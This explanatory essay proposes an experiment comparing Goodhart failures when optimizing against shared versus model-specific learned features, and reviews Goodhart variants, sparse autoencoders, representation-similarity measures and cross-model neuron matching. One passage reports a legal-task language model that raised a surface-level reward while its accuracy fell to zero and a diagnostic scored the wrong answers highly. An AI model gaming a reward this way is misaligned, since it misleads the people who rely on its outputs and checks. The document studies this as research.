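# Experiments comparing optimization against shared and model-specific learned features

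## What the comparison is meant to test

A feature is a quantity inside a neural network that tracks something recognizable in the input, such as an edge at a certain angle, a patch of fur, or whether a sentence is in French. It may be the activation of one neuron or the strength of the network's activity along a direction in a layer. When people train several networks separately, some features appear in nearly all of them and others in only one. One hypothesis is that the widely shared features reflect real structure in the world, while the rest depend more on accidents of a particular training run. If so, shared features should be more likely to keep tracking the same thing when someone searches hard for inputs that push them to extreme values. An experiment can test this by running the same search on both groups and counting how often it produces nonsensical inputs.

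### A search for a dog

Take an image classifier with a neuron that is active on photographs of dogs and quiet on nearly everything else. An experimenter starts from random pixels, computes how a small change in each pixel would alter the neuron's activation, moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises it, and repeats this some hundreds of times. The procedure is activation maximization, and in symbols it looks for

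$$x^{*}=\arg\max_{x}\;\big[a(x)-\lambda R(x)\big]$$

where $a(x)$ is the neuron's activation on the image $x$, and $R(x)$ is an optional penalty, with weight $\lambda$, that keeps the image looking natural.

Sometimes $x^{*}$ is an odd picture of a dog with too many muzzles. Sometimes it is noise that neither people nor other networks recognize as a dog, even though it activates this neuron more than any photograph does. Noise is common when the search has no penalty. *Probing the Probes* (2025), which optimized images toward directions for concepts such as "boat" and "horse", reports that maximizing only similarity to the direction often produces high-frequency artifacts. These resemble adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, often invisible changes that make a network misclassify them. An established feature-visualization method instead produced exaggerated but recognizable parts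 of the concept. The result depends on the search as well as the feature, so a comparison of features has to use the same search for all of them.

The experimenter wanted a picture of a dog but optimized the neuron's activation as a proxy. The proxy and the target are correlated on ordinary photographs. When optimization weakens that correlation, the result is called a Goodhart effect, after the economist Charles Goodhart. The noise pattern is a spurious solution because it scores high on the feature but lacks the property that the feature tracks on ordinary data. Optimization pressure is how far the search has moved from ordinary inputs, which for images can be measured by the number of steps or the size of the change to the pixels.

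The same thing happens with text. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a language model on legal tasks against a reward that looked only at surface features of its answers. It measured optimization pressure by KL divergence, a statistical distance between the trained model's outputs and the original model's. As the permitted distance grew, the average reward rose, but accuracy fell on all 16 tasks and reached zero on nine. A diagnostic score designed to detect the problem also failed. After training, nearly every answer scored about 0.99 on it, yet almost all the answers were wrong. The diagnostic shared features with the reward, which is a good reason to judge the dog pictures by something other than the network that supplied the neuron.

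### Four ways for the link to break

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms and uses $G$ for the goal and $M$ for the metric that stands in for it.

Regressional Goodhart is the mildest kind and, they argue, unavoidable with an inexact metric. In its simple model, $M = G + \text{noise}$, so selecting for a large $M$ selects for both a large $G$ and large noise. If $G$ and the noise are independent, each with mean zero and variance one, then an item that scores 4 has an expected true value of only 2. For the dog neuron, the noise is whatever raises the activation a little without making the picture more doglike.

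In extremal Goodhart, selection moves the search into a region where the usual relationship between the metric and the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is an instrument that reads wind speeds too low once the wind exceeds its design limit. A learned metric can fail in the same way because it is an approximation that fits only the ordinary range. The noise pattern is a plausible example because no training photograph looked like it, so training didn't determine how the neuron should respond to it.

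Causal Goodhart requires an intervention. Suppose that dogs in the training photographs usually stand on grass, and the neuron has come to respond to grass too. A search that adds more grass then raises the activation without producing a dog. In a mild case from *Probing the Probes*, directions derived from a classifier produced horses with more grass or hay around them than directions derived from segmented images did. Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own goals, like the people in the (possibly legendary) story from colonial India who bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones. Adversarial examples are different despite the similar name, because a plain gradient search produces them without any rival agent.

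The experiment mainly tests the regressional and extremal kinds, which require only selection pressure. Causal effects will also occur because changing pixels is an intervention. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models that optimize a learned reward, discusses an equivalent case in which answer length merely correlates with quality, so optimization makes answers longer but no better. In the data, this would look much like the regressional kind. A count of spurious dogs alone would also not clearly separate causal effects from regressional ones.

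### From natural abstractions to a prediction

The reason to expect a difference between shared and model-specific features comes from John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend). In his 2020 essay *Alignment By Default*, he notes that a perfect physical simulation of a forest contains every fact about its trees, but no simple quantity in it represents "tree". Trained networks often do have such a quantity, which can be one neuron, one channel or a direction among a few neurons, across a fair variety of architectures and datasets.

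His explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction. Most details of a tree, such as the exact positions of its molecules, make no difference to anything far away, because noise in between wipes out their effects. Only a short summary survives. A network has limited capacity and can't represent every molecule, so pressure to predict well pushes it toward the summary, and would push other learners toward the same one.

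Wentworth's later post *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* splits the idea into three claims that could fail separately: most physical systems have a low-dimensional summary of the information that matters far away, the concepts people use every day are those summaries, and a wide variety of learners arrive at approximately the same ones. The dog experiment depends most on the claim about learners, but it also needs the claim about everyday concepts, because a person usually decides whether the picture shows a dog. If a feature were natural and present in every network but had no human name, a human judge would mark its optimized images as failures.

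The neuron's activation can be treated as a true part, which follows dogs, plus an error. If many networks have the feature because the world contains dogs, they all share the true part, while much of the error comes from things that vary between runs, such as the random seed or the order of the data. A feature that only one network has may not correspond to anything in the world. Error should therefore make up a smaller share of a shared feature's activation and be less specific to one network, which leaves optimization less to exploit.

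In the comments under the post, Wentworth adds a claim that would strengthen this step. He thinks the space of natural abstractions is approximately discrete, meaning that no natural abstraction is arbitrarily close to another, so pointing near enough to one identifies it unambiguously. If he is right, a network whose feature is close to "dog" has found "dog" itself. If the space is continuous instead, each network could learn a slightly different concept near "dog", and a hard search would find the cases where that concept and "dog" differ.

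Some commenters in that discussion did not accept the premise. One noted that languages, cultures and academic fields categorize the world differently, and proposed separating a modest claim (the abstractions that learners find are useful) from a strong claim (there is a unique set of them). Another pointed to traditional Polynesian navigators, whose spatial concepts Western anthropologists found very hard to follow.

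A more technical remark in the same thread poses a bigger problem for the experiment. Deep networks seem less biased toward smooth responses than human perception is, which lets adversarial perturbations work. All such networks share this trait, so ten networks that agree about dogs because the world has dogs might also agree about some noise pattern because they have the same kind of architecture. The training data can also cause shared errors. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates out the adversarial inputs that exploit real statistical regularities in the data. These inputs differ from the others in that a new network can train on them with the wrong labels attached and still do better than chance on the original test set.

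*Natural Abstractions* (2023), a review of Wentworth's programme by other researchers, proves formal versions of several of his results but criticizes the programme's progress and its relevance to alignment. None of the theoretical work settles how a feature behaves on inputs unlike its training data, and the prediction depends on that.

### The prediction and its rivals

Let $r_S(p)$ be the rate of spurious solutions for shared features at optimization pressure $p$: of the searches that reached a high activation, the fraction whose result lacks the property. Let $r_U(p)$ be the same rate for model-specific features. The prediction is

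$$r_S(p) < r_U(p)$$

at equal pressure, with the same search method and the same judge for both groups. "Shared" has to come with a statement of what differed between the training runs. A feature that recurs over ten random seeds of one architecture on one dataset is weaker evidence of structure in the world than a feature that recurs when architecture, data and training objective all change.

Three other results are possible, and they mean different things.

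- The rates are equal. Networks then agree about dogs on ordinary photographs and fail off them regardless of that agreement, so sharing is no guide to which features can bear optimization. An uninformative test gives the same result, for instance when the pressure is so low that nothing fails or so high that everything does.
- Shared features do better at low pressure and the gap closes as pressure rises. This would suggest that sharing reduces the regressional error and does little about the extremal one, which takes over once the search leaves the region that the training data covered. Mild optimization against shared features would still be worth something.
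- Shared features do worse. Networks can share a feature because it is an easy shortcut through data they have in common. A background texture that goes with dogs in everybody's photographs would be very shared and very easy to fake. The result could also be an artifact of strength, if shared features tend to have a wider range of activation and the search simply climbs further on them.

A gap that appears only under high optimization pressure would support the hypothesis most strongly, because extremal failures should dominate there.

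The choice of optimization pressures matters because failures are less frequent than discussions of Goodhart's law suggest. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) trained policies in small artificial environments on a proxy reward and tracked the true reward. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward at full pressure was lower than the best reached at any pressure. They also explain geometrically why a drop is less likely when the angle between the proxy and the true reward is small. The natural abstraction argument is in effect a guess that shared features are at a smaller angle to what people want from them. An experiment that tests this at one arbitrary pressure could easily miss the effect, so it should cover the full range of pressures.

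### Sparse autoencoders

Single neurons make awkward test objects because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Much current work therefore takes its features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small extra network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In the notation of Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, with $\mathbf{h}$ for the model's activation vector at some layer,

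$$\mathbf{z}=\sigma(\mathbf{W}_{enc}\mathbf{h}+\mathbf{b}_{enc}),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}}=\mathbf{W}_{dec}\mathbf{z}+\mathbf{b}_{dec}$$

The encoder matrix $\mathbf{W}_{enc}$ and the function $\sigma$ turn $\mathbf{h}$ into a long list $\mathbf{z}$ of non-negative numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each entry $z_i$ is the activation of one latent, and column $i$ of $\mathbf{W}_{dec}$ is that latent's direction. The reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$ adds up the active directions, each in proportion to its $z_i$, plus a constant vector. Training minimizes

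$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert\mathbf{h}-\hat{\mathbf{h}}\rVert_2^2+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{reg}(\mathbf{z})$$

where the first term penalizes poor reconstruction and the second, with weight $\alpha$, penalizes using too many latents. The popular TopK variant enforces sparsity directly, by keeping only the $k$ largest activations.

To run the dog search on a latent, the experimenter feeds $x$ to the model, reads off $\mathbf{h}$, and uses $z_i$ as $a(x)$. Spurious solutions can then come from the SAE as well as the model. The SAE was trained only on activations from ordinary data, so an odd input may produce an $\mathbf{h}$ that the SAE reconstructs badly while $z_i$ is very high. A large reconstruction error on the optimized input is at least a warning that the SAE may be at fault.

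SAEs trained on the same model can learn different latents, which also makes it harder to tell shared features from model-specific ones. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations, with the same data and settings but different random seeds. When latents with similar directions count as matches, the average latent reappeared in about three quarters of the other runs, and a separate group reappeared in almost none. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, after a billion training tokens, about 64% of latents were stable at $k=64$, 56% at $k=128$ and almost none at $k=256$. A latent with no match in a second model may therefore be missing because of the SAE's seed, not because it is model-specific.

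The unstable latents also differ from the stable ones in kind. In Gerasimov and colleagues' data, they fire less often (on 0.18% of tokens, against 0.44%), and automatic explanations link them to fragments of spelling far more often. An optimizer has few spurious ways to activate a latent for the letters "ing". If the model-specific group contains many such latents, it could look robust for reasons unrelated to natural abstractions.

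### The nearest existing experiments

The full comparison would optimize against shared and model-specific features using the same search and equal optimization pressure, with a separate judge of the results. Nobody appears to have published it, though an informal version may exist on a blog or forum. Two published designs come close in different ways.

*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) trains a single SAE on three vision models: DinoV2, which learns from images alone, SigLIP, which learns from images paired with text, and a standard vision transformer, which learns from class labels. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all three share the same latents, and the loss trains the code computed from one model's activations to reconstruct the activations of all three. The researchers then pick one latent and run activation maximization once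 per model, which gives three images of what is nominally the same concept. The method has the shared features and the search that the comparison needs, but it uses the images to show how each model encodes the concept and does not count failures. It also changes only the phase of the image and preserves the magnitude, which probably keeps out much of the noise the comparison would need to count.

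*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) tests optimized images on other networks. The experiment starts from a photograph of one class and changes it until a network's activations near its output match those for a photograph of another class, then shows the result to a different network. With ordinary networks, the changed image still looks to a person like the starting photograph. With networks trained to resist adversarial examples, it shows recognizable parts of the target, such as a fish's fins and texture without the dark water behind it, and more resistant networks agree more on such images. But the optimization is against a whole layer, so the experiment compares kinds of network rather than shared and unshared features. On ordinary photographs, more resistant networks agreed less in their predictions. Klabunde and colleagues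 conclude that universality is partial at best.

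## Measuring how alike two models' representations are

Before matching individual features across two networks, it helps to know how similar the networks are overall. The usual method is to run both networks on the same $n$ inputs and record the activations of one layer in each. The first network's activations form a matrix $X$ with one row per input and one column per neuron. The second network's activations form a matrix $Y$, whose rows correspond to the same inputs but which often has a different number of columns. A layer's representation is the mapping from inputs to these rows, and a similarity measure computes a single score from $X$ and $Y$.

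### Why the columns do not line up

If column 12 of $X$ corresponds to a neuron that responds to dogs, column 12 of $Y$ may have nothing to do with dogs, even if the two networks differ only in their random seed. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's outputs unchanged, so the order of the columns is arbitrary and depends on the initial weights.

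Reordering is only the simplest case. The next layer begins by multiplying the activation vector $\mathbf{h}$ by a weight matrix $W$, and for any invertible matrix $V$,

$$W\mathbf{h}=(WV^{-1})(V\mathbf{h})$$

A network with activations $V\mathbf{h}$ and weights $WV^{-1}$ therefore gives the same outputs. $V$ could be a permutation, a uniform scaling, a rotation (which mixes the neurons but preserves all distances) or a map that stretches some directions more than others. Each neuron's nonlinear function limits which of these can occur exactly in a real network, but two runs can still spread the information about dogs over their neurons differently.

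A useful similarity measure gives the same score when a representation changes in a way that doesn't matter. Researchers disagree about which changes matter, which explains much of the variety among measures.

### The common measures

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which came from neuroscience, compares distances between inputs, so the columns never have to match. In the version that Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, use,

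$$\mathrm{RSA}(X,Y)=\rho\,(D^X,D^Y),\qquad D^X_{ij}=1-\frac{\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}_j}{\lVert\mathbf{x}_i\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{x}_j\rVert}$$

where $\mathbf{x}_i$ is the row for input $i$ and $\rho$ is the rank correlation over all pairs of inputs. The score is high if pairs that are close together in one network also tend to be close together in the other.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of the neurons in each network such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible:

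$$\rho_1=\max_{\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}}\ \mathrm{corr}(X\mathbf{a},Y\mathbf{b})$$

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the most correlated pair of weighted sums, one from each network's neurons. It then finds further pairs, uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations. Applying an invertible linear map to either representation does not change the score, because the weights can undo the map. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) argues that this is too permissive. If a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, weighted sums of its neurons can generally produce any list of numbers, so every pair of networks gets the same score, even random ones. CCA also counts a low-variance direction as much as a high-variance one. The variant SVCCA reduces both problems by discarding the low-variance directions first.

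Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) keeps the relative strength of the directions. After subtracting the mean from each column,

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The numerator compares every neuron in one network with every neuron in the other, so nobody has to pair them. Equivalently, as *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains, CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables of similarities among inputs.

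A small example shows how it behaves. Take four inputs and two neurons, with column means already zero:

$$X=\begin{pmatrix}5&0\\-5&0\\0&5\\0&-5\end{pmatrix},\qquad Y=\begin{pmatrix}3&4\\-3&-4\\-4&3\\4&-3\end{pmatrix}$$

Each row of $Y$ is the matching row of $X$ turned through about 53 degrees. The products are

$$X^\top Y=\begin{pmatrix}30&40\\-40&30\end{pmatrix},\qquad X^\top X=Y^\top Y=\begin{pmatrix}50&0\\0&50\end{pmatrix}$$

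The squared entries of $X^\top Y$ add up to $900+1600+1600+900=5000$. Those of $X^\top X$ and $Y^\top Y$ each add up to 5000 too, so CKA is $5000/(\sqrt{5000}\cdot\sqrt{5000})=1$. Yet no neuron in the first network matches one in the second, since the correlations between individual neurons are only 0.6 or 0.8 in absolute value.

If $Y$ is instead a single neuron unrelated to $X$, with activations 1, 1, −1 and −1 on the four inputs, both entries of $X^\top Y$ are zero, and so is CKA. Exact zeros are rare, though. If $Y$ is $X$ with its second and third rows swapped, so that two sets of activations belong to the wrong inputs, every entry of $X^\top Y$ is 25 or −25 and CKA is $2500/5000=0.5$. The average CKA over every possible order of the rows is 2/3. With so few inputs per neuron, a CKA of 0.6 would not be evidence of similarity.

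Multiplying the second neuron of $X$ by three and comparing the result with $X$ gives a CCA of 1 and a CKA of 0.78. Whether the lower CKA is informative depends on what caused the difference in scale. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of small linear networks to compress and reconstruct data, with different initial weights and separate training samples. For any one sample, the best solutions differ only by an invertible linear map. Under plain gradient descent, none of 48 pairs came within 0.01 of a perfect CKA at any finite sample size they tested. With weight decay, a penalty on large weights, pairs agreed reliably from 4,096 examples up. A low CKA can therefore come from the training method even when the networks have learned essentially the same thing.

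Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap drops distances altogether and looks only at which inputs are close to which. Let $A_i$ be the set of the $k$ inputs nearest to input $i$ in the first network, and $B_i$ its counterpart in the second. The score is the average fraction of neighbours that the two sets have in common:

$$\frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lvert A_i\cap B_i\rvert$$

A score of 1 means that every input has the same neighbours in both networks. Two unrelated networks score about $k/(n-1)$ on average, whatever their width.

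Model stitching is a test of function. An experimenter joins the lower layers of network $f$ to the upper layers of network $g$ with a small map $h$, usually linear plus a constant, and trains only $h$:

$$F=g_{\text{upper}}\circ h\circ f_{\text{lower}}$$

If $F$ performs well, the upper half of $g$ can work with what the lower half of $f$ computes. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) describe how Lenc and Vedaldi stitched together two networks, one trained on images of objects and the other on images of scenes, with good performance. Early layers were more interchangeable than later ones. Good performance is weaker evidence of similarity than it may look, because $h$ can select whatever $g$ needs and discard everything else in $f$. Koepke and colleagues cite work in which networks behaved compatibly while their internal representations remained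 misaligned.

| Measure | Same score after permuting or rotating neurons? | After uniform scaling? | After any invertible linear map? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA (cosine distance) | Yes | Yes | No |
| CCA | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SVCCA | Yes | Yes | Only if it keeps the same directions |
| Linear CKA | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stitching with a linear map | Yes | Yes | Yes, if $h$ trains well |

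### The claim that representations converge

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the hypothesis that networks trained with different objectives, data and modalities (kinds of input, such as images or text) are converging on one statistical model of reality as they grow. It resembles Wentworth's claim that many learners arrive at the same abstractions, but it concerns whole representations.

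Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on more tasks had more similar representations. In a second experiment, vision models were given 1,024 images from Wikipedia and language models were given the captions. Better language models had higher nearest-neighbour overlap with the vision models, measured with $k=10$.

Their theoretical argument concerns an idealized learner that judges whether two observations occurred close together in time. With enough data, the inner product of its representations of events $a$ and $b$ becomes, up to a constant,

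$$\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

which is larger the more often the events occur together relative to chance. If images and captions each correspond one-to-one to events, these probabilities are the same in both modalities, and both learners end up with the same similarities. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) offers a related theorem for a family of networks that learn by predicting one part of their input's representation from another. Their solutions coincide up to a rotation, provided that the modalities depict one world and the training pairs relate the same states of it.

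Huh and colleagues acknowledged that real images and captions aren't one-to-one (no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech"), that their highest image–text score was only 0.16 out of 1, and that researchers' shared preferences and hardware could also cause convergence. In the dog experiment, features that recur because of shared preferences or hardware would be no more natural than the rest.

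Much of the later dispute is about what to compare such a score with. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, set the baseline by chance. They shuffled the pairing of images and captions many times and took as their threshold $\tau$ the score that only about 5% of shuffles exceed, then rescaled:

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

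The correction matters because two effects raise the raw scores of larger models even when the representations aren't similar. CKA between independent representations rises with the number of neurons per input, as in the four-input example, and searching for the best-matching pair of layers in a deeper model is more likely to turn up a high score by chance. After calibration, the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them.

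In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) kept this baseline but questioned the conclusion that the agreement is only local. They compared the models' minimum spanning trees, the sets of links that join all inputs with the smallest total distance, and found that the overlap also remained after calibration and generally grew with model capability. The trend flattened when they required link lengths to match too. Shi and colleagues then found that about 88% of the shared links joined an input to its nearest neighbour, so the trees add little evidence of long-range agreement.

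Shi and colleagues also found that calibrating a maximum over layers can itself remove or reverse a trend. Across three sizes of LLaMA-1, calibration changed the rank correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85, though three sizes are too few to establish a trend. When they fixed the layer in advance and used the original preprocessing, calibrated CKA kept the sign of its trend in all four model families. A different normalization reversed the trend in one family, even for nearest-neighbour overlap. They regard convergence in overall geometry as an open question, which is justified given how sensitive the results are to preprocessing.

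Koepke and colleagues instead used the similarity between two models that take the same kind of input as a ceiling. When they enlarged the collection searched for neighbours from 1,024 items to 15 million, image–text overlap at $k=10$ fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while same-modality pairs still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. In a small collection, two models may share a neighbour because nothing closer is available. In a large one, a car photo's nearest neighbour in the vision model may show a car in the same pose, while its caption's nearest neighbour in the language model may describe the same make of car.

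When $k$ grew in proportion to the collection, the overlap stayed stable, so the similarity between the modalities is in broad categories. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the drop to the same change of scale. *Escaping Plato's Cave* (2025) had already objected that most of the evidence was observational and established compatibility only at a coarse level.

Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models no longer follow the original upward trend on reasoning benchmarks. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) traces this partly to the short, noisy Wikipedia captions. With detailed human-written captions, the correlation between a language model's score on a general-knowledge test and its overlap with a vision model was 0.66, compared with 0.46 on the Wikipedia set. The baselines included untrained networks,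 same-modality pairs, and models trained jointly on images and text. Separately trained vision and language models had overlap scores above 0.3, higher than some jointly trained models but well below the roughly 0.5 of same-modality pairs. The trend with capability may therefore be real, but image–text agreement is far from complete.

### Choosing models and layers for the dog experiment

These scores are most useful for grading how related two models are, which gives some meaning to the word "shared". Shi and colleagues found that as the collection grew, overlap at fixed $k$ barely changed for copies of one language model that differed only in seed, fell moderately for pairs of different vision models, and fell steeply for vision–language pairs. The hardest of these tests for a dog feature is therefore to recur across a vision–language pair. Architecture also matters. In *Universality and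 individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), networks trained on the same small tasks clustered by architecture under both SVCCA and CKA.

The comparison should also include untrained networks. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained image classifiers on artificial pictures with controlled shapes, textures and colours, and used RSA to compare models. The trained models resembled an untrained model more than they resembled models trained on a different task. Features that were easy to extract also gave more consistent representations across runs than hard ones. A feature's recurrence across models may therefore partly reflect how easily this kind of network extracts it, which would favour the shortcuts that a search can fake.

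The scores also help in choosing layers. Herbst and colleagues compared every layer of one model with every layer of another and found the highest image–text overlap between layer 21 of the vision model and layer 30 of the language model. The final layers never gave the best match, so comparing the models only at their outputs would have missed it. *Graph-Based Similarity of Neural Network Representations* (2021) describes a reasonable check on any measure, which is to compare two networks that differ only in their initial weights and see whether each layer scores highest with its counterpart.

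A similarity score for a whole layer does not identify which individual features two models share. The rotated example had a CKA of 1 even though no neurons matched, and matching single neurons or latents takes a separate procedure. CKA can also be close to 1 when some neurons have no counterpart in the other network. Suppose two networks each have two uncorrelated neurons. The first is identical in both networks and has ten times the standard deviation of the second, which has no counterpart in the other network. CKA is then $10{,}000/10{,}001$, or 0.9999, but a search on the second neuron would push activations in a direction that the networks do not share.

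Koepke and colleagues compared a vision model and a language model using only the strongest few directions of variation in each, then added weaker ones step by step. Three directions accounted for 80% of the weight in CKA, and with those alone the RSA score was 0.75. Adding the weaker directions lowered it to 0.55. Each model ordered the weaker directions consistently, so they weren't noise. Herbst and colleagues similarly found that about 100 dimensions captured most of the image–text agreement, although the language models had 1,536 to 5,120. An experimenter could choose to check whether a candidate feature lies mostly inside such a common subspace, but neither group tested this by optimization.

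All these scores are also computed on ordinary inputs, while optimizing an input for "dog" leads to inputs unlike those. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a philosophical version of this objection, called the disjunction problem. If a neuron is active on dogs and also on a certain noise pattern, its activity might represent "dog" or "dog or that noise", and correlations alone aren't enough to tell which. Both interpretations fit the neuron's activity on photographs equally well, so two networks could have identical scores on every photograph and still respond differently to the noise.

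## Finding individual features that recur across models

To find out whether a second network also has a dog neuron, a researcher can run the same photographs through both networks and look in the second for a neuron whose activation rises and falls with that of the first network's dog neuron. This method matches features after training. The other main method trains one dictionary of features on several networks at once, aiming for each entry to represent the same thing in all of them. Either method can put a feature in the wrong group, which makes an experiment comparing optimization against shared and model-specific features less reliable.

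### Matching neurons by correlation

In 2023, researchers matched neurons across a varied set of vision models and named the recurring ones Rosetta Neurons. In 2024, Gurnee and colleagues looked for recurring neurons in small GPT-2 language models trained from different random seeds. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) extended the search to language models with up to 30 billion parameters and vision models with up to 5 billion. It compares models from different families, so architecture and data differ as well as the seed.

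The method needs a common list of positions at which to compare activations. Two language models often cut the same text into different tokens (words or pieces of words), so the researchers keep only the cuts that both models make and average each neuron's activation over the spans in between. For two vision models, they stretch one grid of image patches to fit the other. Let $m_t^u$ be the activation of neuron $u$ at position $t$, with mean $\mu_u$ and standard deviation $\sigma_u$ over all $N$ positions. The similarity between neuron $u$ in one model and neuron $v$ in the other is their Pearson correlation:

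$$\mathrm{sim}(u,v)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\frac{m_t^u-\mu_u}{\sigma_u}\cdot\frac{m_t^v-\mu_v}{\sigma_v}$$

Neurons $u$ and $v$ count as a match only if each is the other's nearest neighbour, meaning no other neuron in $v$'s model correlates better with $u$, and no other neuron in $u$'s model correlates better with $v$. Suppose the second network has no dog neuron, and the first network's dog neuron correlates best with a fur neuron. That fur neuron will probably correlate best with a fur neuron in the first network, so the rule drops the false match. But the rule sets no minimum correlation, so two neurons can be each other's best match and still be only weakly correlated. Researchers choosing features to optimize should probably add a minimum.

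Larger models turned out to have more Rosetta Neurons but a smaller proportion of them. The number of matches followed a power law

$$\lvert\mathcal{R}\rvert=c\,x^{\alpha}$$

where $x$ is the average number of neurons in the two models and $\alpha$ lay between about 0.5 and 0.7. With $\alpha=0.6$, a pair of models with ten times as many neurons has only four times as many matches. The trend held in language and in vision, and also when the researchers required a neuron to recur in three model families. Two controls suggest that the matching procedure did not create it. Untrained networks gave few matches and no trend with size. When the researchers shuffled the positions in one of two trained models, so that the activations no longer belonged to the same inputs, only about 20 to 100 matches remained.

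Dravid and colleagues attribute the shrinking proportion to a shortage of neurons. In their model, a network represents more features than it has neurons, and the importance of the $r$-th most important feature falls as $r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta>1$. The best allocation gives each of the most important features a nearly clean neuron and spreads the rest over neurons that mix several features. Each training run can mix them differently, so only the clean neurons match across models. The number of clean neurons grows as $x^{1/\beta}$, which reproduces the observed exponents if $\beta$ is between about 1.4 and 2.

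Other measurements fit this explanation. In larger vision models, an AI judge rated a larger share of Rosetta Neurons, and a smaller share of other neurons, as responding to a single concept. In one language model, a Rosetta Neuron for JavaScript identified the JavaScript functions in a collection of code in several programming languages with an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 is perfect. A non-Rosetta neuron that also activated on JavaScript scored 0.09, barely better than random choice.

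This explanation means that, in the dog experiment, a neuron without a match may be a mixture of features that both networks have rather than a feature unique to one. One network might devote a neuron to dogs while the other spreads the same information over twenty mixed neurons. If the model-specific group were made up of unmatched neurons, most of them would be mixtures, and a search could activate a mixture through any of its component features. The researcher would then learn about mixing but little about natural abstractions.

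### Matching the latents of sparse autoencoders

SAEs separate many of these mixtures, so latents are better candidates for matching than neurons. The procedure for matching them across two models is the same, with latent activations in place of neuron activations. Because a latent is inactive at most positions, the researcher has to decide whether to keep the zeros. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson et al., 2026) keeps them, since a position where only one latent in a proposed pair is active is evidence against the match.

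They tested this kind of matching on Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, four language models of one to two billion parameters from different developers. They trained a separate SAE on each model and matched every latent to its best-correlated latent in another model's SAE. Several latents could share a match, so the result is an upper bound on what any one-to-one pairing could achieve. The median correlation was 0.45. Matching two SAEs trained on Qwen3 with different seeds gave 0.77. Because even SAEs from the same model fell well short of 1, 0.77 is a better baseline for the cross-model result, although it comes from a single pair of SAEs.

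When two SAEs are trained on the same model, a researcher can match their latents with less compute, and without input data, by comparing the latents' directions. Two latents count as a match if the cosine similarity of their directions is at least 0.7.

The cosine test does not work across separately trained models. It is often undefined because the models' activation vectors have different widths. In this experiment, Gemma's had 1,152 entries and Qwen's had 2,048. The test also fails when the widths are equal, as the rotated example from the previous section shows. The feature that is 5, −5, 0 and 0 on the four inputs has the direction $(1,0)$ in the first network and $(0.6,0.8)$ in the second. Its activations agree perfectly, so the correlation is 1, but the cosine between the directions is 0.6, which would count as no match. If the rotation were 90 degrees, the cosine would be 0. Cosine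 can still be useful between a model and a fine-tuned copy of it, because fine-tuning usually leaves the axes roughly in place.

### Two reasons for a missing match

If network A's SAE has a dog latent and network B's has none, B may lack the feature, or B's SAE may have missed it because of its random seed. The list of matches is the same in both cases.

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) removed the first case to measure how often the second occurs. It trained SAEs on a single model, with the same data in the same order, and changed only the random seed. To compare two SAEs, it paired their latents using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. It counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same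 partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

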